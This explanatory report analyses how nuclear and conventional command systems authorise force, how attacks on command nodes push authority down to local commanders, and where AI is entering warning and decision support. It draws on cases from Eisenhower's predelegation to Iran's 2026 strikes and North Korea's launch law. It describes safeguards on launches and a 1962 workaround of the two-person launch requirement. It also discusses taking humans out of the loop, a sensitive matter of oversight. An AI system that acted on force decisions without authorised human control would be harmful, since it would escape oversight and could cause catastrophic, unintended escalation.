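# Unauthorised Action and Automatic Retaliation in Automated Military Command and Control

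## How military commands authorise force and where automation enters

Command and control means the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders direct military forces. It has to carry an order to use force from the person entitled to give it to the people or machines that act on it, and stop them from using force without one. Nuclear forces have the most elaborate version, because one mistaken launch could kill millions of people. Conventional missile batteries, air defences and drones use much the same arrangement of sensors, headquarters, radio links and weapons.

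Such a system can fail when an enemy attacks its command nodes, which are the people, headquarters, relays and data centres that warnings or orders must pass through. Suppose that a wartime strike destroys a national headquarters and its main radio relay. A missile commander in the field has working weapons but has heard nothing for an hour, and decides that the government has been destroyed. The commander fires, although the head of government is still alive in a bunker and is arranging a ceasefire.

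The chain of command can also fail with every link intact. Suppose a faulty warning computer reports forty incoming missiles when none have been launched. A preset rule then launches a counterattack, or a leader with six minutes left to decide approves the one the software recommends.

### One order in six steps

The American procedure is the easiest to follow because much of it is public. The US Department of Defense handbook chapter *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* describes how warning reaches the president. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) follows an imagined Russian first strike from the first signals to the launch crews.

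The chain starts with sensing. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of rocket motors, and ground radars track the objects in flight. Computers do most of the detecting and tracking while operators watch the results.

In the assessment step, staff combine the tracks with intelligence reports, view the event on automated displays and confirm it by voice with the sensor sites. For the highest confidence, the Department of Defense looks for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared. The commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command, the joint US-Canadian warning command, then judges whether the warning is valid. Nearly everything the commander looks at to make that judgement has passed through software.

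The third step is a conference over secure lines between the president, the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces. Hays describes an escalating series of scripted calls. Participants assess the warning data in the early calls, hold a missile attack conference if the evidence grows stronger, and oversee the sending of orders in the last call.

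In the United States, only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. A military aide carries the "football", a briefcase with war plans and communications equipment. The president picks an option and confirms their identity with codes from a card called the "biscuit".

The Pentagon's command centre turns the choice into a short encrypted order called an emergency action message and broadcasts it over several paths at once. These include satellites, ordinary radio, and aircraft that trail long antennas to send very low frequency signals, which can reach submarines under water.

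The crews carry out the launch order. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) describes them opening safes, comparing the codes inside with those in the message and, if they match, preparing and firing the missiles. It gives the time for this as two to seven minutes for land-based missiles and 15 to 20 minutes for submarines.

According to Hays, an intercontinental attack would give 15 to 30 minutes of warning. A president who wants to fire land-based missiles before the attack reaches their silos may therefore have as little as eight minutes for all of the first five steps, and less if the attack comes from a nearby submarine. No publicly known rule requires a president to launch within that time. Hays notes that American plans also contain elements of waiting for the first detonations, or for the whole strike to end, before retaliating.

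### Authority and means

American doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2), the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that carry warning to leaders and orders to nuclear forces. Shanahan, a retired US general, complains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that people often conflate the two.

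The difference between NC2 and NC3 matters for almost any claim about AI. A government can truthfully promise that no machine will order a launch, which is a promise about NC2, while filling NC3 with software that shapes what the president sees. NC3 also has no clear boundary. According to Shanahan, the Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites an estimate of more than 200 across the US military, most of which also serve conventional missions.

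### The always/never dilemma

Hays reduces the design to two requirements: nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and nobody must ever be able to use them without that order. Meeting one requirement can make the other harder to meet, a problem known as the always/never dilemma. A lock that stops a rogue officer can also stop a loyal one whose code never arrived. A backup command post can keep sending orders after the Pentagon is destroyed, but it is also another place from which an unauthorised order could come. The E-6B aircraft, for example, relays messages to submarines and can itself launch Minuteman III missiles.

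Preventing the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons depends on several safeguards. Authentication codes show where an order came from. A Pentagon duty officer reads out a sequence of letters, and the president must give the matching response from a card. Crews then separately check the order against codes in their safes. Coded locks, called permissive action links, keep a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. The two-person rule requires two authorised operators to confirm and act independently. Under split knowledge, no one knows enough to complete the critical steps alone.

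It is less clear how much the locks protect missiles. Hays presents these locks, called permissive action links, as the last technical safeguard on most American weapons, while acknowledging that modern details are secret. Blair and colleagues write that technicians unlock the links on silo-based and submarine missiles before mounting the warheads. If that is right, the effective barrier in the field is the unlock code sent with the launch order.

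A limited order carries a selective code, which unlocks particular missiles for particular targets. But a president who is boarding a helicopter and expects to lose contact has reasons to release codes for follow-on strikes as well, or even a universal code that unlocks every land-based and submarine missile. Crews with these codes could physically launch without further orders from the president. Ten people control a squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and two "votes" among them are enough to launch. Revoking this permission is slow because new codes must be physically delivered to each base and submarine. This often takes a full day at a missile base, and a submarine may need days or weeks just to return to port.

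Blair and colleagues conclude that no command system can offer both wartime flexibility and complete protection against unauthorised launch. They rely on an analysis of procedures, since nobody has fought the limited nuclear war they describe, but it shows that this protection is strongest before the first order and weakens just afterwards.

### Unauthorised, accidental and inadvertent use

The Department of Defense says its system must prevent "accidental, inadvertent, or unauthorized" access to nuclear weapons. These words describe different failures when applied to the use of weapons. Use is accidental when a weapon fires or detonates unintentionally through a technical fault or a slip. It is inadvertent when someone with proper authority deliberately orders it because of a false belief, such as one caused by a mistaken warning. Unauthorised action is the use of force that no competent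 authority has ordered or permitted in advance.

Codes, locks and the two-person rule mainly guard against unauthorised action, and locks also help prevent some accidents. They do not prevent inadvertent use. If the president orders retaliation for an attack that never happened, the authentication codes match, both officers agree and the locks open as designed. Authentication confirms who gave the order, but not whether the warning behind it was true.

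Under predelegation, the central leadership gives commanders permission in advance to fire if certain conditions are met. A commander who fires under those conditions has acted with authority, even if the leadership would by then have refused, so the result is unwanted delegated action rather than unauthorised action.

The helicopter example can produce either failure. If a submarine crew carries out the president's back-up plan, unaware that a ceasefire has begun, that is unwanted delegated action. If the crew instead uses the universal code against targets outside any plan, the action is unauthorised. The enemy could not tell these launches apart, but the remedies differ. Tighter codes would stop a crew from going beyond the plan. Stopping a crew that is following the plan requires either narrower original instructions or someone who can still reach the crew to cancel them.

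### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and officials describe human control by a person's place in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself, but a person can intervene to stop it. With humans out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene.

These labels fit single steps better than whole systems. In an American nuclear launch, people are in the loop at decision and execution, but sensing is largely automated. Hays records that General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, promised the Senate in March 2025 that a human would be in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. Read literally, "informing" extends that promise to every alert a computer generates.

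Buyers of warning software want more choice over how much to automate. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, requested a system to fuse data on missile and space threats. According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), its alerts should suit an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop or a fully automated workflow. The unit also asked for direct machine-to-machine links into command and control, and for results to be displayed within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably two. That time limit applies only to the display, not to how long a person then takes or whether a person is involved at all.

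### AI in command systems in late 2026

Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that American early warning is semi-automated and that people still interpret its output. She reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to filter out false missile tracks by an object's speed, shape and altitude. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to enter NC3 mainly through warning and decision support, and also see a use for it in routing messages through networks under attack. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how conflicts escalate, but warns against reducing human involvement in launch decisions.

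*Pentagon Reveals New AI 'Acceleration' Strategy* (Machi, 2026) describes the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which calls for AI across all military functions. But the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Their nuclear example was AI in NC3 cybersecurity. The table sets out the public position for the American nuclear chain.

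| Step | Already automated | AI proposed or in use | Reserved to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Detection and tracking by satellites and radars | In development by 2024: rejection of false tracks (Agahi) | Voice confirmation from sensor sites |
| Assessment | Warning displays and much data processing | Sought: data fusion and scored alerts (Military Times) | Judging whether an attack is real |
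| Conference | Secure links only | Proposed: language models for advice on escalation (Peters) | Discussion and recommendation |
| Decision | Nothing | No public proposal to hand over the choice | The president's choice |
| Transmission | Encryption and broadcast over several paths | Under way: cybersecurity (War on the Rocks). Proposed: message routing (Saltini and colleagues) | Issuing the authenticated order |
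| Execution | Missile flight after launch | Discussed: authentication and fault checks (Hays) | Comparing codes and turning keys |

Conventional and intelligence tools are outside this chain but feed into it. The US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets in the 2026 war with Iran, according to Agahi. That same spring, an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly flagged a Chinese ship as carrying nuclear-weapons-related components and nearly led to an American boarding operation, according to a Pentagon account in The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*. Justin Lynch, a defence specialist at the Special Competitive Studies Project, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that an analyst had apparently used a chatbot to help write the report. No nuclear command system was involved, but the false report nearly caused a confrontation between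 two nuclear powers.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues from government documents and contracting records that AI is entering "left of launch" work, meaning efforts to predict an enemy missile launch and disable the missile first. This evidence concerns tools for attacking other countries' arsenals, so it is relevant to how safe other nuclear powers feel, but it doesn't show that AI is inside the American launch chain.

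A New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies found that Chinese military researchers worry that American AI could help find and strike China's nuclear missiles (Stanciuc, 2026, *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*). According to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*, which covers the same review, two researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences imagined a scenario in which AI cuts American nuclear decision time from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. No public evidence suggests that the United States can do this or plans to.

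Much less is public about China's own nuclear command. The Rocket Force, which controls most of the country's nuclear missiles, is studying how AI could help missiles get through defences, but this concerns weapons more than command. Two Chinese military institutes warned in 2026 that AI could amplify false information throughout the chain of command. Saltini and colleagues say that China has a simpler NC3 system with no Cold War equipment to retrofit, so it could adopt new technology quickly.

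Russia is the hardest case to judge. Its best-known automated system is Perimeter, the "Dead Hand" retaliation system of Soviet origin, which two former US officials discuss in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. Perimeter long predates modern machine learning, so we can infer little from it about whether Russia now uses AI in nuclear command.

In September 2025 Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal NC2 decision procedures. The finding still holds for the decision to launch, as nothing public shows the United States, Russia or China planning to give that decision to an AI system. It was probably too strong on NC3 when he wrote it. Cotton had already told the Senate of opportunities to move toward adopting AI "into the nuclear systems architecture", and by July 2025 Saltini and colleagues thought it highly likely that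 integration had begun.

Part of their evidence is weak. They cite work by OpenAI and Anthropic with the US nuclear weapons laboratories and the agency that oversees them, but research and risk testing there are very different from use in a command centre. Cotton's testimony and the later cybersecurity work are better evidence that the United States intends to put AI into parts of NC3. It is unknown whether any country already uses AI in operational warning or launch systems. The lack of public information is poor evidence either way, because even the American rules for certifying NC3 equipment are classified. Shanahan also predicted that AI was almost certain to enter the systems around nuclear command, and it already has.

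## How attacks on command nodes pass authority to local commanders

Leaders began giving subordinates the power to launch nuclear weapons decades before AI had any role in command systems, because they feared decapitation, an attack meant to kill leaders or cut them off from their forces. A government that takes this threat seriously has to let others act in its place, which increases the number of people who might act wrongly.

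Command systems are tempting targets because they have few critical nodes. Daryl Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, estimates that an attacker would have to hit about 500 targets to destroy America's nuclear missiles, bomber bases and submarine bases, but that the country probably has only a few dozen critical command nodes. John Steinbruner judged in *Nuclear Decapitation* (1981) that 50 nuclear weapons would probably end any coherent direction of American strategic forces, although individual crews could still retaliate with terrible effect. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, argued in *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) that analysts misjudged the nuclear balance when they counted only the weapons that would survive a first strike, since those weapons are of little use if nobody can send them an order.

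According to Edelman's *The Three-Body Problem* (2026), American officials last worried seriously about decapitation in the early 1980s. He thinks they should worry again, because China and Russia have both tested anti-satellite weapons and worked on systems that could deliver a warhead from orbit.

### How a threatened leader ends up delegating

A leader who expects an attack on the capital can move missiles away from bases that the enemy has already mapped, but Press points out that this achieves little by itself. If the dispersed missiles still need a code from the capital, an enemy can disable them all by destroying the capital. So the leader also has to send out the ability to launch, as codes, keys or unlocked warheads.

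A disciplined officer with the right codes will still wait for an order. If the order may never come, the leader must also hand over authority, either through predelegation or through devolution, in which command passes to a successor when its holder dies or loses contact. In either case, the officer needs some way to tell whether that authority has taken effect. For the crew of a missile truck in a forest, the main evidence may be a silent radio, but jamming, a cyber intrusion or a broken generator can cause the same silence as the death of the government.

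Giving local commanders the ability to act alone makes unauthorised action easier, because a rogue or panicking officer no longer needs anyone else's help. If they are also given the authority to act, they may use it in ways their superiors did not want, and neither better locks nor more reliable officers would prevent that.

Press notes that dispersing missiles and switching on wartime radio networks can also look like preparation for a first strike, which gives the other side a reason to strike sooner. The leader has reason to react to even minor damage to the command system, because an attacker may only need to delay orders long enough for other weapons to reach the missiles.

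Governments respond to these pressures differently. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver distinguished assertive control, under which leaders tightly restrict commanders' ability to use the weapons and accept that an order might not get through, from delegative control, under which they trust commanders to act and accept a higher risk of misuse. He expected leaders with vulnerable arsenals and little warning time to delegate, and leaders who distrust their officers to keep assertive control. An insecure government with a small arsenal has both problems, so Feaver's theory doesn't give a clear prediction for the countries where it would be most useful.

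### Eisenhower, British submarines and Malmstrom

In 1959 President Eisenhower approved instructions that let a few senior commanders use nuclear weapons if the United States or its forces were attacked and there was no time or no means to get a decision from the president. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, published declassified versions decades later. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied command arrangements in the Pacific as a RAND Corporation analyst, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that commanders there had passed the permission further down the ranks. He also found that bad radio conditions cut the Pacific headquarters off from Washington for part of most days. One of the two conditions for using nuclear weapons, being unable to get a decision from the president, was therefore routinely met in peacetime.

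Later presidents kept a version of these instructions, which became badly outdated. According to notes of a White House meeting in October 1968, which the Archive published in 2012, the orders then in force called for commanders to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. The orders applied even if only one of the two countries had attacked, and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. President Johnson approved a change to them.

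Britain delegates much more narrowly. Each new prime minister writes a letter of last resort for each of the country's four missile submarines, and the letter stays sealed in a safe on board. The captain opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government and that neither the prime minister nor a designated deputy is alive to give orders. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one of the checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The instruction may be to retaliate, to hold fire, to use the captain's own judgement or to join an allied navy. The crew can always launch without a code from London, but a submarine at sea is very hard to find, so the captain can spend days checking before acting, whereas Eisenhower's commanders might have had minutes.

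During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Air Force rushed its first Minuteman missiles onto alert at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. The design required crews in two separate launch centres to agree before a missile could fire, but only one centre was ready, so officers and technicians worked around the safeguard to let it launch alone. Scott Sagan, who reconstructed the episode in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), quotes an officer who believed that he could have launched a missile by himself. The president had given up none of his authority, but the physical barrier that enforced it was largely gone, and Washington probably didn't know. Malmstrom is evidence that crisis pressure can pass the ability to launch down to local crews without any decision by senior leaders to delegate it.

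### Thirty-one commanders

An invented example shows why numbers matter. Suppose that an attack cuts off 31 commanders (the number of provincial commands in Iran's Revolutionary Guards), and that each then has a 1% chance of using force when the leadership would not have wanted it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all 31 get it right is 0.99³¹, or about 73%. The chance that at least one gets it wrong is therefore

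1 − 0.99³¹ ≈ 27%.

This would fall below 1% only if each commander's error rate were about 1 in 3,100, roughly thirty times lower than the already low rate of 1 in 100.

Leaders accept this risk because the same arithmetic works for justified retaliation. Say that a single national headquarters has a 50% chance of surviving a real attack and ordering a response. Now spread the authority across 31 commanders, and give each only a 10% chance of surviving with usable weapons and correctly deciding to fire. The chance that at least one retaliates is 1 − 0.9³¹, or 96%. An enemy who knows this has less to gain from killing the leadership. (Eisenhower's instructions were secret, which limits how much they can have added to deterrence. Iran and North Korea have advertised theirs.)

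The weakest part of the example is the assumption that commanders decide independently. Cut-off commanders have had the same training, hold the same standing orders and may hear the same false report. In the extreme case where they all make the same decision, the chance of any wrongful attack falls from 27% to 1%, but all 31 would then attack at once.

A less extreme case is more realistic. Suppose a false report of the capital's destruction has a 2% chance of reaching all the commanders, and each would then have a 30% chance of firing. Independent mistakes are rarer than before, at about 0.4% per commander, which keeps the average error rate at 1%. The chance of at least one wrongful attack is now about 14%, roughly half the original figure. But if the false report arrives, about nine commanders fire together. With independent errors, the chance of nine wrongful attacks is practically zero.

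Correlated wrongful launches of nuclear weapons are dangerous because the victim could explain away one stray missile as an accident, whereas nine would look like an ordered attack. This counts against the possible advantage of having wrongful launches fall in fewer incidents, when even one launch is already a disaster. Correlation also makes vetting individual officers less useful, since even a reliable officer can believe a false report.

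Nobody knows the real error rate. The 1% also applies only when a commander is cut off during an attack, when people are frightened and badly informed, so peacetime reliability is a poor guide to that rate.

### Iran's provincial commands in the 2026 war

The closest thing to a test of such a system came in Iran in 2026, although it involved conventional missiles and drones. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which is separate from the regular army, controls Iran's ballistic missiles. After watching American campaigns in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Balkans, it adopted a "mosaic defence" doctrine in 2005. USIP's *Iran's Military Doctrine* describes the result as 31 separate commands, one for the city of Tehran and 30 for the provinces, which would make it harder for an enemy to break up Iranian command and control. According to Modern Diplomacy's *No One Behind the Wheel* (2026), a 2008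 reorganisation let each command operate in its own zone without central approval. Michael Connell, who wrote the USIP analysis, warned that this could cause unintended escalation, especially in the Persian Gulf.

The system seems to have done little for Iran in June 2025, when Israel killed many senior commanders in the first 48 hours of a twelve-day war. *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (Carvalho and Rego, 2026) describes vacant posts, confusion and missile salvos that became less coordinated as the war went on. Iran prepared better for the next attack. The Guards delegated authority far down the ranks in advance, according to Reuters' *Iran's Revolutionary Guards take wartime lead, ensuring harder line, sources say* (2026), and the deputy defence minister said that each figure in the command structure had named successors three ranks down. Iran thus combined devolution, by naming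 successors, with predelegation, by giving units general instructions.

On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli airstrikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader and commander-in-chief. The National's *Iran's 'mosaic defence'* reports that they also killed the defence minister, the armed forces' chief of staff and the head of the Revolutionary Guards. Iran kept firing, at Israel and at Gulf states that host American forces.

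The next day drones hit the port of Duqm in Oman, a country that had been mediating between Iran and the United States. One struck foreign workers' housing and injured one person, according to The Jerusalem Post. Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, told Al Jazeera that "what happened in Oman was not our choice". He said military units were isolated and acting on general instructions given in advance. Mishra reports in *‘Not our choice’* that Araghchi also said the leadership had already told the armed forces to be careful about their targets, which, if true, means at least some messages were getting through despite the isolation he described.

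Turkey said it had intercepted an Iranian missile on 4 March, and Azerbaijan accused Iran of sending drones against an airport on 5 March. The head of Iran's armed forces denied both claims, according to RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*.

Under the constitution, a council of three held the supreme leader's powers until clerics chose a successor. Its members were President Masoud Pezeshkian, the head of the judiciary and a senior cleric. On 6 March, by Pezeshkian's account, they agreed to stop attacks on neighbouring countries unless attacks on Iran came from those countries. He announced this on television on 7 March and apologised to the neighbours. Hours earlier, Iranian missiles and drones had disrupted flights in Dubai and targeted a major Saudi oil facility, according to Associated Press' *Iran's president apologizes for strikes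 on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026). The strikes continued through that day and into the night.

Pezeshkian's apology then drew criticism at home, and sources told Reuters (2026) that senior Guards were furious about it. On 8 March he told state television that the enemy had misinterpreted his words, according to The New Arab's *Iran’s Pezeshkian backtracks on apology after conservative backlash* (2026). Iran named Khamenei's son Mojtaba supreme leader the same day.

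### Lost control, deliberate policy or a convenient excuse

Associated Press took the strikes of 7 March as a sign that the political leadership could not fully command the armed forces. There is some independent support for this. Kasra Aarabi, a researcher on the Guards at the advocacy group United Against Nuclear Iran, told Reuters that increasingly wild attacks on civilian targets might mean the command structure was starting to degrade. Mohan (2026), in *Mosaic Defence*, writing with six months' hindsight, concludes that coordinated salvos gave way to sporadic launches and that some strikes seem to have gone further than Tehran intended. (Sporadic launches could also come from losing launchers, which American and Israeli aircraft were busy destroying.)

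The case for deliberate policy is stronger for the Gulf campaign as a whole. On the first day, Iran reportedly fired 137 missiles and 209 drones at the United Arab Emirates, and within hours it also attacked Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait. Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* (2026) argues that leaderless units could not have improvised this. The Stimson Center infers a plan from the order of the targets. Iran first attacked American bases, repeatedly hitting radars and communications, then airports and ports, and then oil and gas facilities. Of more than 750 missiles and 2,000 drones launched in roughly the first ten days, only about 180 went towards Israel. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) likewise describes Iranian targeting as selective, focused on strikes that would do the most economic and political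 harm.

These arguments show that somebody planned the campaign, but they are weaker evidence that somebody was controlling it from day to day, because isolated units would also carry out a plan agreed in advance. Araghchi said that Iran had planned its response beforehand. The gradual shift between types of target is better evidence of central direction, though the instructions could have included this too. The Guards also still had a leader. One security official told Reuters that Ahmad Vahidi, their new commander, attended every high-level meeting.

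The apology is a poor test of control because it is unclear whether Iran's rulers had agreed on what they wanted. On the day Pezeshkian apologised, Gholam Hossein Mohseni-Ejei, the judiciary chief and a fellow member of the council, wrote that intense attacks would continue on places in the region that the enemy was using against Iran, according to OPB's *Mojtaba Khamenei, son of Iran's supreme leader, has been named his successor* (2026). The council's order had an exception for countries from which attacks came. A Guards commander who believed this exception covered American bases in the Emirates could fire and claim to be obeying. According to Associated Press, American strikes were not coming from the Gulf states under attack, but the order left commanders to judge that for themselves.

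President Pezeshkian's explanation of the strikes is ambiguous. The New Arab quotes him as saying that the forces, left without commanders, had acted on their own authority. The Star (2026) reports a suggestion that they were following "fire at will" instructions. If units had such instructions, authority to strike had been delegated to them; otherwise, the strikes were unauthorised. Pezeshkian had little reason to be precise, because either version let him express regret without admitting that the government had ordered the attacks.

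Iranian officials had a motive to blame isolated units, because Oman was useful to them as a mediator and Gulf governments were angry. Their account also changed. In the first days of the war Araghchi presented decentralisation as a strength that would let Iran decide when the war ended. By 15 March he was denying that Iran had targeted any civilian sites, according to The New Arab's *Iran's Araghchi denies attacks on Gulf civilian sites, offers investigation* (2026).

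Later events weaken the excuse further. *Chaos in Iran's chain-of-command, questions swirl over who really controls Tehran* (Hilotin, 2026) describes how Araghchi was in Muscat for talks on 11 July, and within a day there were reports of Iranian strikes on targets in Oman. Iran had had a supreme leader for four months by then, so a sudden gap in leadership could not explain the strikes, but disagreement among its leaders might. In late August, Pezeshkian was still defending a collapsed June ceasefire against hard-liners who thought it had conceded too much (Fortune, 2026).

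Most plausibly, Iran chose to attack the Gulf states, planned the attacks before the war, and gave local commanders real freedom over when and what to hit. The March strike on Duqm is the best candidate for an attack that local commanders ordered under delegated authority and the leadership did not want, since it hurt Iran's diplomacy. But the main evidence is a statement by a minister who needed an excuse. No public source shows that a commander fired in defiance of an order he had received.

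The benefit of delegation is easier to establish. In 2026 Iran lost its supreme leader and most of its top officers in a day but kept fighting for months, whereas a smaller shock in 2025 had thrown its command into disorder. Carvalho and Rego caution that the two wars differ in other ways. Before the 2026 war, Iran had seen American forces massing and had time to prepare.

### North Korea's law and constitution

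North Korea's public law provides for delegating authority over its nuclear weapons. The country faces an open threat of decapitation. South Korea's military plans include precision strikes on the North's missile launchers and decision-makers, and the United States and South Korea have simulated such attacks in joint exercises.

A North Korean law of September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over nuclear weapons, with an exception. *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) reports that if an attack by hostile forces endangers the command and control system, a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. The condition covers non-nuclear attacks and can be met while Kim is still alive. A conventional missile that damaged a headquarters might be enough, depending on who decides what counts as danger.

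By contrast, Article 89 of the North Korean constitution that South Korea's government released in May 2026 gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, who is Kim, and lets him delegate authority over their use to the state's nuclear command organisation. The translation in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) uses "may" for this power. The institute's own commentary uses "should", which the translation doesn't support. Article 89 sets no trigger and does not mention Kim's death, an attack or automatic retaliation.

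The 2022 law requires an automatic nuclear strike if the command system is in danger, while the new constitution only permits Kim to delegate authority. Some press reports confused the two texts and wrongly said that the constitution requires an automatic strike if Kim is assassinated.

The two texts also do not show that a machine would release the weapons. "Automatically" could also describe an officer who follows a standing order without asking for permission, and a plan "decided in advance" fits sealed orders at least as well as software. North Korea could have something like Perimeter, the Soviet-built retaliation system, but these texts are not evidence of it.

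Analysts disagree about how much changed in 2026. The Institute for the Study of War calls Article 89 North Korea's first mention of nuclear delegation. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says Article 89 probably just publicises an arrangement that has existed for years, and traces that arrangement to the 2022 law. 38 North seems right about the substance, because a strike that has to go ahead when Kim's command is failing needs somebody other than Kim to carry it out, whether or not the law uses the word "delegate".

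How far down the authority would go is unknown. Article 89 names a central organisation under Kim's own commission, far above the launch crews. If an attack destroyed that organisation along with Kim, the crews would again be waiting for an order. Kim could delegate further, but a ruler who fears a coup has strong reasons not to give generals usable nuclear weapons. He may therefore be promising more delegation in the public texts than he would allow, which would suit him because the promise deters attackers without increasing the risk of a coup.

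### Conventional strikes on shared command systems

An attacker can also threaten a nuclear command system without meaning to. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes this argument in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). Many satellites, radars and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so an enemy in a conventional war has good military reasons to attack them. American early-warning satellites, for example, help missile defences intercept conventional missiles, so an opponent firing such missiles might try to blind the satellites. The United States would then lose part of its warning of a nuclear attack and could not be sure that the opponent hadn't intended this.

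Acton calls this misinterpreted warning. It can happen without carelessness, because the attacker knows that its aim is limited and may not realise how the attack looks to the other side. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review listed non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command and warning systems among those that might justify a nuclear response.

Press sees the American way of war as part of the problem. Almost every major US campaign since 1991 has opened with strikes on air defence radars, military communications and leaders. Against a nuclear-armed enemy, the same strikes might amount to a decapitation attempt, whether or not Washington intended one. The most exposed countries are those that plan to use nuclear weapons to stop a conventional war they are losing, among which Press names Pakistan, North Korea and Russia. Such a country would need to track the battle, know which of its own weapons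 have survived, order a limited strike and then negotiate, all while under bombardment. Retaliating against targets chosen beforehand is much less demanding. Even modest damage to their command systems could therefore push these governments towards dispersal and predelegation.

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 came close to this situation. On 10 May Indian missiles hit Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi. The New York Times reported that the base is a short distance from the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which oversees Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. A former American official told the newspaper that Pakistan's deepest fear was the decapitation of its nuclear command. India had an ordinary military reason to hit Nur Khan, which is a hub for transport and refuelling aircraft. Pakistani officials could not know from the strike alone whether India also meant it as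 a warning about the nuclear headquarters.

Pakistan announced a meeting of the authority that controls its nuclear weapons, and its defence minister then denied that one was scheduled. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire the same day. No public evidence shows that Pakistan dispersed nuclear weapons or delegated authority over them. The episode supports the claim that conventional strikes can land close enough to nuclear command to be misread, but it doesn't show that they lead to delegation. Pakistan's main reform afterwards centralised control of its conventional missiles, which it put under a single new command in August 2025, according to Mohan. He considers Iranian-style decentralisation unlikely in Pakistan because the army is so centralised.

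Kimball (2026) counts India's action as an attack on infrastructure related to nuclear weapons in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. His wording could also suggest that AI-enabled autonomous weapons carried out the attack, but he gives no evidence for this. The next crisis between India and Pakistan may be harder to contain because rival great powers now back them for the first time, as Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) note in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*.

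### Whether AI-aided targeting adds to the pressure

If AI makes leaders easier to find, they have more reason to arrange for others to act after their death. The New Republic credits AI with enabling the killing of Iran's leadership in 2026, but no public evidence shows how much AI targeting tools contributed compared with spies, intercepted calls and satellite images. Israel had already killed much of Iran's high command in 2025. In 2019, Press listed AI as one of six trends that make hidden forces easier to find; the others include sharper sensors and drones that watch an area continuously.

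The history of delegation is another reason not to give AI too much weight. Iran designed its provincial commands between 2005 and 2008, and North Korea passed its law in 2022. The timing of Article 89 is weak evidence that it was a response to Khamenei's death. North Korea's assembly met in March 2026, only weeks after he died, but according to 38 North the published constitution probably combines amendments from several sessions going back to 2021.

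However, the pressure depends on leaders' guesses about what their enemies can do. The best public figures are from The New Republic, which reports that one product from Rhombus Power, a US defence contractor, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. That 22% error rate is too high for a strike that has to find every launcher, but a leader in Pyongyang can't assume that classified systems are no better. That leader has also just watched the United States and Israel kill a head of state on the first day of a war.

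AI-aided tracking could shift authority to local commanders even without an attack. A leader who expects any phone call or convoy to give away their position will communicate less. Reuters suggested that fear of assassination might explain why Mojtaba Khamenei stayed silent in the days after his appointment, although his physical condition was also unknown. When a leader hides from surveillance, local commanders have to make more decisions themselves, much as they would if an attack had cut communications.

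AI might also calm a crisis. Rhombus officials told Politico that their system had detected activity at Pakistani bases that an observer could have mistaken for nuclear preparations, and had correctly classed it as harmless. The claim is a company's account of its own product, but the mechanism makes sense, because a government that can see its rival isn't preparing to attack has less need to disperse its forces or delegate authority.

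Leaders who fear being targeted have options other than delegating launch authority. Edelman wants the United States to spend more on airborne command posts and on rehearsing presidential succession, which would keep authority near the top even if the president died. The United States, Russia and China can all afford this. North Korea has few command nodes and little money to protect them, and its enemies openly plan to kill its leader. If better AI targeting pushes any nuclear-armed state to give launch authority to local commanders, it will most likely be North Korea.

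## Systems designed to retaliate automatically

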